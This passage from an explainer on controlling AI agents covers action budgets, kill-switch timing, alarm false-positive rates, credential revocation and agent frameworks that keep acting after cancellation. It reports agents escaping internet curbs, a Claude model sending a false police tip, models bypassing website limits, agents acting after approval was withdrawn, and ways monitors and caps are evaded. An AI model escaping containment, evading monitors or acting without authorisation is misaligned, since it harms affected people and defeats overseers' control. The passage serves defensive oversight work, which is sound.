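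If the estimates behind the reserves are sound, the operator can limit the chance that any reserve proves too small. Suppose the operator wants that chance to be at most 5% over 100 actions. Each reserve must then be large enough that the loss has at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of exceeding it, because 100 × 1/2,000 = 5%. These reserves use up the budget sooner than the actual losses would. Unlike Khan, Chen doesn't return the unused part immediately, so legitimate actions may have to wait for approval.

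Chen tested the idea in a simulation with five customer-service cases, including a routine return, a refund flagged for fraud and a request to delete an account. The simulated losses included the cost of wrongly refusing a customer, so blocking everything would not count as a perfect result. "Authority released" is the share of actions that the system allowed, weighted by how consequential they were:

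| Control | Authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 75% | $287 |
| Priced actions, budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |
| Priced actions, budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Priced actions, budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Priced actions, budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

The budgets are in reserve units, not dollars. At 700 units, pricing released slightly more authority than the fixed cap and roughly halved the loss. This result is encouraging, but Chen wrote both the five cases and the rules that assigned losses to them. A shop would have to estimate reserves from its own records before it could expect similar savings. The last row shows that a budget large enough to cover every action provides no protection.

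#### Ten coupons instead of one refund

One of Chen's stress tests shows how repeated small actions can get around any cap on single actions, including the shop's $50 ceiling. With a budget of 500 units, the system blocked a $500 refund because the refund's reserve was 675. It then allowed ten $50 coupons, which gave away the same amount. Each coupon was within the limit for small payments, so each had a reserve of zero.

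Chen's remedy is to add up the payments that one merchant makes to one customer over a period. If the total is E dollars, the reserve is:

reserve = 1.5 × (E − 50), or zero if E is below 50

Ten coupons now have the same reserve as one $500 refund (1.5 × 450 = 675). The system also has to price the whole group before it sends the first coupon. Otherwise it would allow coupons one by one until the budget ran out, and some of the money would already be gone.

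Totals per customer would not protect the shop from its faulty agent. If the agent refunded $50 to each of 380 different customers, every customer's total would stay at $50 and every reserve would be zero, but the shop would still lose $19,000. The shop also needs a total for each credential, which the $2,000 budget provides.

The gateway also has to recognise the same action in different forms. In another test, an agent sent a command to delete a database table through a general database tool. A simple version of the system treated the command as an ordinary outside request, set a reserve of 230 instead of the 1,000 for a deletion, and allowed it. Chen fixed the error by making the gateway read the command before setting the reserve.

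#### Tests with live models

Chen also let three models, gpt-4.1-mini, gpt-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, propose changes to a real database. One task involved a table that looked unused but was still needed. With a budget of 500 units, the system prevented all the losses in 30 runs across two tasks. This was expected, since the harmful actions far exceeded the budget, but it confirms that the refusals worked whatever the models proposed.

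After the first refusal, the models averaged between 1.0 and 2.4 more proposals that needed a reserve. The model that made the most on one task made the fewest on the other. An operator who sets an alarm on refused calls can therefore expect a few repeats from an agent that is working normally, and would need to measure how many are normal for each task.

A budget of 6,500 units was enough to allow deleting the table, which required a reserve of about 6,360. Both GPT models deleted it in all five runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two. The system worked as designed, since the operator had granted enough budget for the deletion. The operator should forbid any action that the business could not survive, or always require approval for it, however much budget remains.

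## Deciding when to cut an agent off

A budget runs out by itself, but someone or something has to trigger a kill switch. In several incidents in 2026, hours or weeks passed before that happened.

### From the harmful call to the order

After the first harmful call, there has to be a signal, such as an alarm or a complaint. Someone then has to judge whether the signal is real and work out which credential the agent is using. Finally, a person or rule with the authority has to order the cut-off.

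In the shop example, the person who noticed the problem at 12:12 knew which agent was at fault and could cut it off at once. In a larger company without a refund budget, the same 12 minutes might pass like this:

| Time | Event | Most the company could have lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The agent starts issuing wrongful refunds | $500 |
| 12:04 | An alarm goes off | $6,500 |
| 12:07 | An employee checks some refunds and finds no complaints behind them | $11,000 |
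| 12:10 | The employee finds the agent's credential | $15,500 |
| 12:12 | A manager approves the cut-off | $18,500 |

Each minute of delay costs up to $1,500. If the alarm included the credential's identifier, the employee could skip searching for it and save up to $4,500. Letting the employee suspend an agent without asking a manager would save up to another $3,000.

Knowing which credential to cut off also keeps the response small. Japan AISI, the government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations may suspend a whole system unnecessarily if they can't tell how far an incident extends.

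It can be unclear who has the authority to cut off an agent that comes from a vendor. IT Brew raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should do it when AI is part of business software. The two companies can settle this in their contract, before an emergency.

### Delays in 2026

OpenAI's August 2026 statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the company's monitoring detects concerning activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

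On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted a public chatbot, although the company had intended it to have no live internet access. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). A human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but staff did not stop the run manually until about two and a half hours later. If the alert had OpenAI's highest priority, the teams missed their deadline by about two hours.

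An automatic shutdown should have ended an OpenAI agent's run but failed. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the failure led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped. Staff may have taken the missing shutdown as a sign that the run was acceptable. An alert can prevent this misunderstanding by showing whether the automatic stop worked and including an instruction for the reviewer to stop the agent by hand if it didn't.

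Anthropic took much longer to discover that one of its Claude models had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model submitted the tip on 18 July, during an automated test on randomly selected websites. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later, and shut down the test, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

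The tip was one of several unintended actions that Anthropic reported in October. Its models had also exploited simple coding flaws, avoided requirements for tokens or fees, and got around other limits on websites. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal, but it turned off internet access for all internal tests of Claude, instead of only the faulty ones, until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

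An earlier review found similar delays. Anthropic began examining transcripts of its hacking tests on 23 July and stopped all of those tests the same day, at least 12 weeks after the earliest incidents in April.

A company can also receive a signal and fail to act on it. OpenAI had warning signs weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

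### What can raise the alarm

Spikes in calls are easy to detect because the gateway already counts calls. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular, quoted by IT Brew, also suggests watching for unusually large data requests and repeated refusals. These signals can reveal an agent that is stuck in a loop or working quickly through a database, but they miss harm that takes few calls. The agent in OpenAI's September run sent only 18 more questions after the outside chatbot first answered it, and the PocketOS agent deleted a database with one call.

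An alarm on unusual tools or destinations compares each call with the agent's past work. If the shop's agent has only emailed customers with open complaints, an email to an unknown address stands out even if the agent sends just one an hour. The alarm won't flag wrongful refunds, because issuing refunds is part of the agent's job. It will also go off after legitimate changes, such as a new tool. If the agent was already misbehaving when the operator recorded its normal work, the alarm will treat that misbehaviour as normal.

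Decoy records, also called canaries, are fake entries that no legitimate task needs, such as a customer who doesn't exist. Three US agencies suggested them in October to catch agents that have exceeded their intended boundaries, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A lookup of the fake customer is strong evidence of a problem, although a legitimate search of the whole database could also return the record. Decoys miss any agent that doesn't touch them. The shop's faulty agent refunds real orders and might never open the fake record.

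A spending threshold catches fast financial losses. If the shop set an alarm at $500 of refunds in an hour, the faulty agent would set it off almost immediately with its first burst of ten refunds. An agent issuing one wrongful $50 refund an hour would probably never reach the threshold, and neither would one that was only stealing customer records. A faulty batch of lamps could also set off the alarm by causing many valid refunds.

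People outside the operator's company may notice harm that its own systems miss, so the operator should give them an easy way to report it. But customers who receive a refund they never asked for have little reason to complain, and victims may not know that anything has happened. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organisations affected by the hacking tests had detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them. In Philadelphia, the police website's safeguards flagged the false tip as spam, and it never reached the staff who vet tips.

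Another AI model can review an agent's work for problems that simple thresholds miss. OpenAI's monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity. They pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of actions. Such a review could spot a customer lookup followed by an email to a stranger, even though each call looks normal on its own. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

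A reviewing model can still be misled. Fortune (2026) notes in its coverage of OpenAI's system that an agent's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its actual aims. Operators who rent a model from another company usually can't inspect its internal activity, so they have to rely more on the agent's tool calls.

Any of these alarms can also break without anyone noticing, because a broken alarm looks the same as one that hasn't been triggered. The US agencies therefore want shutdown policies to cover monitor failures and tampering as well as misbehaviour by agents. The shop could test its alarms every hour by sending a harmless call that should set them off.

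### How many honest tasks a rule would interrupt

Harmful tasks are so rare that even an accurate alarm will mostly flag harmless ones. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which a model reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A rule that wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a million would have produced about 481 false alarms in that search.

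The same problem arises on a smaller scale in the shop. Suppose that:

- the shop's five agents together handle 2,000 complaints a day, or 100,000 in 50 days
- one complaint in 10,000 leads an agent to do something harmful, which makes 10 in 50 days
- an automatic rule catches 90% of the harmful tasks
- the rule wrongly flags 1% of the honest tasks

In 50 days the rule catches nine harmful tasks and interrupts about 1,000 honest ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. In general, if p is the share of tasks that are harmful, d the share of harmful tasks the rule catches, and f the share of honest tasks it wrongly flags, then:

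share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The shop could make the rule stricter by requiring more evidence before it flags a task. Or it could keep the original rule and have a slower check review each alarm before anything is suspended. The table uses assumed rates: the stricter rule catches 70% of harmful tasks and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones, while the slower check clears 95% of false alarms but also 10% of real ones.

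| Rule | Harmful tasks caught in 50 days | Honest tasks interrupted in 50 days | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 9 of 10 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Stricter rule | 7 of 10 | 100 | 6.5% |
| Original rule with a slower check | About 8 of 10 | 50 | 14% |

The combination does best here, but it lets the agent keep working while the slower check runs. The gateway could hold the flagged call until the check finishes, which would delay about 20 honest complaints a day.

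The damage from a false alarm also depends on how much work the credential covers. Each agent receives a new complaint about every four minutes, so suspending an agent for 15 minutes delays about four other complaints. If each complaint had its own credential, the shop could suspend work on only the complaint that set off the alarm.

A rule can be worth having even if 99% of the tasks it interrupts are harmless. If each interruption of a harmless task costs the shop $5 in staff time, the original rule costs about $5,000 in 50 days. It pays for itself if each of the nine harmful tasks it catches would otherwise have cost more than about $560. At a hospital where each interruption cost $500, that threshold would be about $56,000.

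All these rates are invented. An operator can measure false alarms with a record-only trial, as for a new rate limit. The share of harmful tasks caught is harder to measure because real incidents are rare. The operator has to plant faults in a test system and count how many the rule catches. Published figures are scarce. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how many false alerts have led it to stop research jobs through Control Room, its central stop system.

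### Manual and automatic cut-off

An automatic rule can act before a person has read the alert. Participants in a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a detector for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. OpenAI lets its monitoring model stop an experiment without waiting for a person if the case is serious enough, according to Clubic.

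People are better than automatic rules at recognising a harmless explanation. An employee who knows that the shop sold faulty lamps will understand why refunds have tripled, while a simple rule will suspend the agent on the shop's busiest day. A malicious customer who learned what triggers the rule could also write messages designed to get agents suspended.

OpenAI's 30-minute deadline is a compromise between the two. People make the decision, but if they are still unsure at the deadline, they should pause the activity. The shop can't wait that long. With its original settings and no refund budget, it would allow 1,810 refunds, worth up to $90,500, if the alert and the review took an hour.

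An operator can work out the deadline for cutting an agent off from the largest loss the business can bear. Suppose the shop can afford to lose $2,000, which is 40 refunds, and the agent can issue that many in a minute. Revoking the agent's credentials takes 20 seconds, which leaves the shop 40 seconds to detect the problem and decide what to do. No employee can reliably do that, so the shop needs either an automatic rule or a tighter limit on refunds.

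### Slowing, suspending and revoking

The operator can match the response to the strength of the evidence and the harm still possible:

| Response | When to use it | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent down | The activity is unusual but may be honest, and the shop could bear the loss from the calls still allowed | Refunds rise to three times their usual rate |
| Suspend the credential | Harm is likely, the next call could do serious damage, or the reviewer can't rule out a problem by the deadline | The agent refunds several orders that nobody complained about |
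| Revoke the credential | Someone may have copied the key, or the operator no longer trusts the agent that holds it | A call arrives under the agent's key from an unknown machine |

Slowing the agent down gives people time to investigate. Suppose an alarm goes off ten seconds after noon, when the agent has issued 15 refunds, and immediately cuts the agent's limit from 30 calls a minute to six. The shop can still afford 25 refunds, which would now take just over four minutes. Subtracting the 20-second lag leaves the reviewer nearly four minutes to decide. If nobody responds in that time, the gateway should suspend the credential automatically.

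A lower rate limit can still let through a single call that deletes a database, so the operator should immediately suspend an agent with that power if it behaves strangely.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews the whole course of a long task for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. This limits the disruption from false alarms, but the user wants the task finished and may let it continue too readily. For agents that can move money or disclose data, the operator should have someone else decide whether to resume.

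The operator also has to decide what to do about similar agents, because a planted instruction that has misled one of the shop's agents may reach the other four. The shop can slow those four down while it investigates, and suspend any that behave the same way.

Before lifting a suspension, the operator should find the cause and check that the alarms would catch it next time, for example by replaying the incident in a test system. If the alarms don't go off, the agent should stay suspended.

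### Is the switch or the detection more important?

According to Cybernews, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, compared the company's kill switch to a car's airbags, which are necessary even when the car works as designed. He said that companies that deploy agents with a kill switch "stay in control". Ariel Parnes of Mitiga replied that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it".

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed kill switches under human control, while its co-founder, Bill Gates, called a kill switch "not enough" and urged continuous automated monitoring, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*.

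The delays in 2026 mostly support Parnes and Gates. A faster switch would not have helped during the 72 days before Anthropic discovered the false police tip. OpenAI's September run supports both sides, because the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes but the automatic shutdown then failed. Parnes and Kurtz disagree less than their slogans suggest, since CrowdStrike sells its switch as part of a platform that monitors agents, and Parnes accepts that companies need a way to stop them.

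### What official guidance and law require

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The document uses the US government's term "super intelligence" for AI.

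The practices that National Law Review summarises cover most of the steps between a harmful call and a safe restart. Operators should define what each agent may do, monitor it in real time and keep it away from the monitoring systems and their logs. When something goes wrong, they should automatically shut down the affected activity, pause similar agents and revoke any credentials that the agent accessed. Before restarting, they should check that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work. Although the practices are voluntary, National Law Review expects courts and others to use them as a benchmark for reasonable conduct.

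The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. If text planted by an attacker led the shop's agent to issue refunds, the agencies would treat those refunds as instructed, so the case would fall outside the definition. The shop would need to cut the agent off just as quickly, so its rules for doing so shouldn't depend on who caused the misbehaviour.

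In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Mitiga's chief operating officer criticises the NIST practices for another omission. They call for monitoring the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, but not the tokens and permissions an agent uses to act on other systems. An operator whose main control is a credential should also monitor how that credential is used.

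Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to watch for unexpected behaviour, override the system's output, and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A credential switch may not be enough, because refusing an agent's calls halfway through a job can leave the job in an unsafe state.

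The high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, credit decisions and law enforcement. An ordinary refund agent probably falls outside it. The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Operators should check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to them.

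The US has no equivalent federal law yet. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers to be able to slow, suspend and shut down their systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee as of 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, a California Democrat, wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress takes over in January.

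The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If a company offers such a system to others, the bill applies only if the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order them to slow or shut down the system. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day.

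The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion that prompted it. Politicians also disagree about who should control the kill switch. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, wants the companies that own the models to control it, not the government.

The shop is far too small for the bill to cover. Even for the companies it does cover, a 15-day reporting deadline would do little to speed up the decision to stop an agent that can issue 30 refunds a minute.

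## Checking that a revoked agent has stopped

At 12:12:20 the shop's gateway is refusing every new call under the faulty agent's credential. But suppose the payment company is still processing three of the agent's refunds, ten of its emails are waiting in a queue, and a sub-agent it started earlier has its own token. Refusing new calls under the agent's credential does not stop this in-flight work, which the shop's systems accepted before the cut-off.

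### Three refunds, ten emails and a sub-agent

The three refunds have already passed the gateway. The payment company received them under the gateway's own credential, which is still valid, so it will complete them unless someone intervenes. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' permissions, explains that stopping a submitted request takes the cooperation of the service carrying it out. The shop has to ask the payment company to cancel the refunds, which is possible only if the company offers cancellation and the money hasn't moved yet.

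If the connection broke before the payment company replied, the shop may not know whether a refund went through. Sending it again could pay the customer twice, so someone should first check the payment company's records.

A mail program takes the emails from the queue and sends them with its own login. It will send all ten unless it checks the agent's credential just before sending each one, which requires every queued email to carry the identifier of the credential that created it. Without those identifiers, the operator can pause the whole queue and pick out the ten emails by hand.

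After an operator revokes an agent's credential, a sub-agent with its own token keeps working until that token expires or someone revokes it, unless the gateway also checks the status of the parent's credential. Sub-agents can get their tokens through token exchange, in which a program presents one token and receives another. The IETF's *RFC 8693* sets out the standard method. The operator should test whether revoking the first token on their own server also invalidates the second.

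The sub-agent should come first because only it can start new harm. If its token allows 30 calls a minute, it can refund up to $1,500 a minute, while the three refunds can cost at most $150 in total. The emails come next because they may contain customer records, which nobody can retrieve once the emails are sent. Pausing the queue for ten minutes delays other agents' emails but does little lasting damage.

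Revocation also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The refunds it issued between 12:00 and 12:12 stay paid, and the shop has to recover the money or accept the loss. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for agents spread over many systems, therefore requires the record of a revocation to include the actions the agent had already completed and the harm that is still possible. It also requires the software running the agents to report any sub-agent it can't reach.

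### Six stages from the order to the last effect

The shop also needs to know whether every copy of its gateway has stopped accepting the credential. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) divide a revocation into six stages. They assume that the credential's issuer sends a notice to one or more receivers, which pass it on to the gateways.

| Stage | What has happened |
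|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has stored a notice for delivery |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has verified the notice and saved it |
| C4 | Every gateway has begun refusing the credential and has sent a receipt |
| C5 | No action under the credential has taken effect during a set observation period |

The revocation is complete only if the issuer has recorded it and every gateway passes the last two stages:

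complete = C0 and, for every gateway, C4 and C5

Stages C1 to C3 can't show that a revocation is complete. Two revocations can have identical records through C3, after which every gateway refuses the credential in one case, while in the other a gateway never receives the revocation and allows a refund. A test that stops at C3 would give the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about one of them.

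The shop's gateways look up the credential's status themselves and don't depend on a notice, so the shop can skip C1 to C3 but still has to check C4 and C5.

#### Half the gateways miss the update

Liu and colleagues tested the difference on 16 cloud machines, eight of which were gateways. Two receivers each served four gateways. In each round, they revoked a session at Keycloak, an open-source login server, and then sent 225 calls through the gateways. Each call that a gateway admitted wrote one file or one database row. They counted the files and rows in the file store and the database, so they didn't have to trust the gateways' reports.

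When every gateway received the update, no call got through. The researchers then blocked the connection between the second receiver and its four gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and saved the notice, but its gateways admitted all 112 calls sent to them, and every call took effect. After the researchers removed the block, the gateways refused every call. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a second set of 16 machines.

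The researchers had assigned 112 of the 225 calls to those four gateways in advance, so the design fixed the result at 49.78%, and this figure doesn't estimate how often revocations fail. If only one of the eight gateways had been blocked, about an eighth of the calls would have taken effect. The experiment does show that gateways can still admit everything even when delivery is reported as successful.

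Once a receiver has acknowledged a notice, the sender has no reason to send it again. Keycloak also lets receivers request pending notices, but an acknowledged notice is no longer pending, so the request won't return it. One remedy is to repeat the notice until every gateway has sent its receipt. The 15-second expiry on the shop's stored answers also helps.

#### A live agent after revocation

The researchers also tested a working agent, which ran on OpenAI's older gpt-4.1-mini and performed ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition. They revoked its access after its first tool call finished but before it received the result. When the revocation update reached the point of enforcement, the agent made 31 later calls across all its runs, and the system denied them all, so nothing changed. When the update didn't get through, the agent made 344 later calls. The system allowed them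 all, and they caused 145 changes to files or the database.

The two totals don't measure the same behaviour, because the agent could react to each result. An agent keeps working if its calls succeed, but may soon give up if they are refused. The test also covered only one model and ten tasks, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice. But the 344 calls produced 145 effects, so an operator has to check the tools as well as the gateway's call count.

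Liu and colleagues built a monitor that can report a revocation as complete, partly enforced, indeterminate or violated. If an action takes effect after the cut-off, the verdict stays "violated" even if a gateway's missing receipt arrives later. The revocation was complete in only one of eight test cases. Accepting C3 as proof wrongly passed the other seven, and accepting gateway receipts wrongly passed five. The monitor classified all eight correctly, though its makers also chose the cases. It covers only the gateways on its list, so the operator still has to look for any that are missing from it.

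### Agent frameworks that act after a stop

An operator may try to stop in-flight work with the cancel function of the software that runs the agent, but that software can record a task as cancelled even though it ran to completion. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents' tasks in the cloud and on local devices, reports a test in which tasks were cancelled after the third of twelve steps. The system recorded every task as cancelled, but only the programs that checked for cancellation before each step stopped at that point, while the rest completed all twelve steps.

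Khan's *Stop Means Stop*, the July 2026 study of six agent frameworks, found a similar gap in approval pauses. Suppose the shop's agent requests two actions in the same step, a refund that needs approval and an email telling the customer the money is on its way. The framework pauses the refund but sends the email before the manager decides. If the manager rejects the refund, the customer has already received a false promise.

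Khan's scripted workflows gave these results:

| Framework | Acted during an approval pause | Acted after cancellation | Acted after a reported timeout | Repeated an action on resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes | No | No |
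| CrewAI | Has no approval step before actions | Yes | No, but it reported the timeout only after the action had finished | Not tested |

In the Python frameworks, tools on separate threads kept running after cancellation, but interruptible tools stopped in the three frameworks where Khan tried them. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on limiting damage in groups of agents, describes the same difference in a newer version of the OpenAI Agents SDK. Cancelling a run there interrupts an asynchronous tool the next time it waits for something, but doesn't stop a synchronous one. Because tools in the same framework can behave differently, the operator has to test each one.

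Khan also tried Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably, which avoided repeating completed actions after a restart. Cancellation worked only for tasks that regularly reported their progress, because Temporal delivers the cancellation in its reply to those reports. A task that sent no reports still carried out its action after the cancellation.

In LangGraph, the approval failure depends on the step in which an action is scheduled. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows, and all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps ran during the pause, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on the same path. A developer using LangGraph can avoid the problem by giving each approval request its own step.

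#### How often live models triggered the failure

The failure occurs only when a model requests a consequential action together with another call. Khan chose three tasks that tend to produce this combination and ran each of four models 300 times on LangGraph. LangGraph carried out the consequential action during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs. It did so every time a model requested the combination. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of the 215 runs and DeepSeek's model for none.

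The overall rate of 18% therefore does not predict the rate in ordinary work. Khan also recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o and Claude used tools in a customer-service benchmark. Neither model combined a consequential action with a harmless lookup in any of these turns, but GPT-4o requested several consequential actions at once in 9 of the 52 turns where it requested any. Operators can search their own logs for such combinations before deciding how urgent the problem is.

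#### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair is a separate gate that every tool must check before it acts. The gate holds an action that needs approval until someone decides. It refuses actions that a person has rejected, actions it has already released once, and anything from a cancelled run. With the gate in place, no action took place during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. It also blocked the failures Khan had found in all six frameworks. In a small test on customer-service tasks, it released all 20 legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each.

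Like the kill switch, this gate depends on complete mediation and has to fail closed. Each action also needs an identifier that stays the same when the framework repeats the action, or the gate will treat the repeat as new. Developers can forget to connect a tool to the gate, so Khan also tested the gate on a machine whose network allowed no other connection. A forgotten tool then failed with an error instead of acting unnoticed.

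Even this gate can't recall a refund that it has released and the payment company is processing. The shop's own gateway can do much the same for late calls if each task has its own credential and the shop revokes that credential when someone cancels the task.

### When a permission is fully retired

Even when several signs indicate that an agent has stopped, they can be wrong. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an operator receives a successful reply to a cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees the agent's program exit. But a queue has already accepted one of the agent's messages, and a worker on another machine can still act on it.

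Zhu and Wang call a permission fully retired when no further action can take effect under it and the operator can account for everything accepted earlier. In outline, they require the following:

1. A permanent record ends the permission, and from then on nobody can issue new credentials under it.
2. Every system where an action can take effect sets up a barrier and refuses later requests under the old permission.
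3. Each system accounts for every relevant action that it accepted before its barrier was in place.
4. Every message between systems has one recorded outcome: accepted, refused or expired.
5. Shared work continues only if another valid permission covers it and the system records the change.

The fourth requirement catches work in transit. The gateway may report an empty queue just after passing an email to the mail program, and the mail program may report an empty queue just before the email arrives. Both reports are true, but the customer will still receive the email.

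The fifth applies to the refund agent that the customer-service and returns agents share. A refund that the customer-service agent requested can continue only if the system confirms that the returns agent's permission covers that refund.

#### Why "unknown" has to be a possible verdict

The check can find that a permission is retired, that it is still active somewhere, or that there isn't enough evidence to tell. Suppose the shop's mail provider sends no receipt and offers no way to look up a job, block it or make it expire. A provider that has dropped the email then looks the same as one that will send it tomorrow, and no method can reliably tell which is the case.

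Zhu and Wang don't let a timeout or repeated failed retries change a verdict from "unknown" to "retired". If the shop gets an unknown verdict on the ten emails, it should keep watching for them and plan as if they will be sent, along with the customer records in them. It should also prefer providers that can confirm a cancellation.

The practical evidence for the method is slight. The test suite has 17 cases, all run locally with simulated actions and no real payment, mail or agent service. Five of the runs compare ways of stopping an action that a worker has already scheduled. The action went through in the two runs that only cancelled the task and in the one that ended the permission without setting up a barrier. The system blocked it in the two runs that ended the permission and set up a barrier. All 17 cases gave the expected outcomes, but Zhu and Wang wrote the cases themselves. A shop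 that adopted the method would still have to find out what each of its providers can confirm.

### Checking again at the moment of effect

A barrier works because the system checks the permission at the moment it acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes that a service carry out an action only if a current approval covers that exact action and the facts behind the approval still hold. The service checks the approval and makes the change in one indivisible step, so nobody can withdraw the approval in between.

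Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had published and fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it. One of those, in OpenClaw, let a queued action run after someone had tightened the policy. The shop's ten emails would go out in the same way if the mail program relied on a check made when they were queued.

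The facts a service checks must also belong to the same approval. Suppose a manager approves a refund for an order, and the order then changes. The manager approves a refund for the new version but then withdraws that second approval. A service that checks each fact separately finds one approval still in force and another that matches the current order, so it pays. Under Santos-Grueiro's rule, the service refuses the refund because the first approval is out of date and the second has been withdrawn.

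#### What agents do when permission changes

Operators can't count on agents to notice a withdrawn permission. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks, with instructions to act only while an approval and its conditions held, then changed the approval, or something it depended on, while the agent was working. Without any notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the unauthorised action in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. In some of these runs, nothing the agent could read would have revealed the change.

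A notice reduced the totals to one for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5-7B, still completed unauthorised actions in 10 and 15 of 36 runs respectively. In some of its runs, Qwen had already sent the request before the notice could arrive. Telling a revoked agent to stop may therefore prevent pointless retries, but it doesn't replace enforcement. When the services checked authorisation at the moment a change would take effect, they applied no unauthorised changes, whichever model made the request.

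#### When another company carries out the action

The shop can't place its own check inside the payment company's system. The shop's gateway can check the agent's credential immediately before sending a refund, but revoking the credential a moment later won't stop that refund.

If the other company cooperates, the shop can issue a reservation, which is a permit for one exact action that works once and soon expires. The other company's system uses up the permit in the same step as it acts. A reservation can outlive a revocation, but only briefly. If it lasts τ seconds and each company's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, then:

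latest use after issue = τ + 2ε

With a ten-second permit and clocks accurate to half a second, the action could take effect up to 11 seconds after the shop issued the permit. The shop would have to add those 11 seconds to its revocation lag when calculating how long harm could continue. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the software that checks approvals added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds, so leaving out the check would save very little time.

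### A revocation drill

Only a test on the running system can show whether the gateways, queues and sub-agents all respond to a revocation. The drill below follows the normal, fault and recovery phases that Liu and colleagues used. It should run on the production gateways, because a separate test system may lack the forgotten gateway or faulty cache that causes a failure. The drill's refunds should go to a test account and its emails to an internal mailbox.

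1. List every gateway, tool, queue and sub-agent that the credential can reach. Take the list from the deployment system, not from memory.
2. Create a test credential and use it to send one marked call a second directly to each gateway, bypassing the load balancer. Each mark contains the gateway's name and a serial number. Confirm that the calls take effect at the tools, because otherwise a later absence of effects would prove nothing.
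3. Start some in-flight work: three slow refunds, ten emails that will wait in the queue for a minute, and a sub-agent with its own token.
4. Revoke the credential with the procedure that staff would use in an emergency, and record the time of the order.
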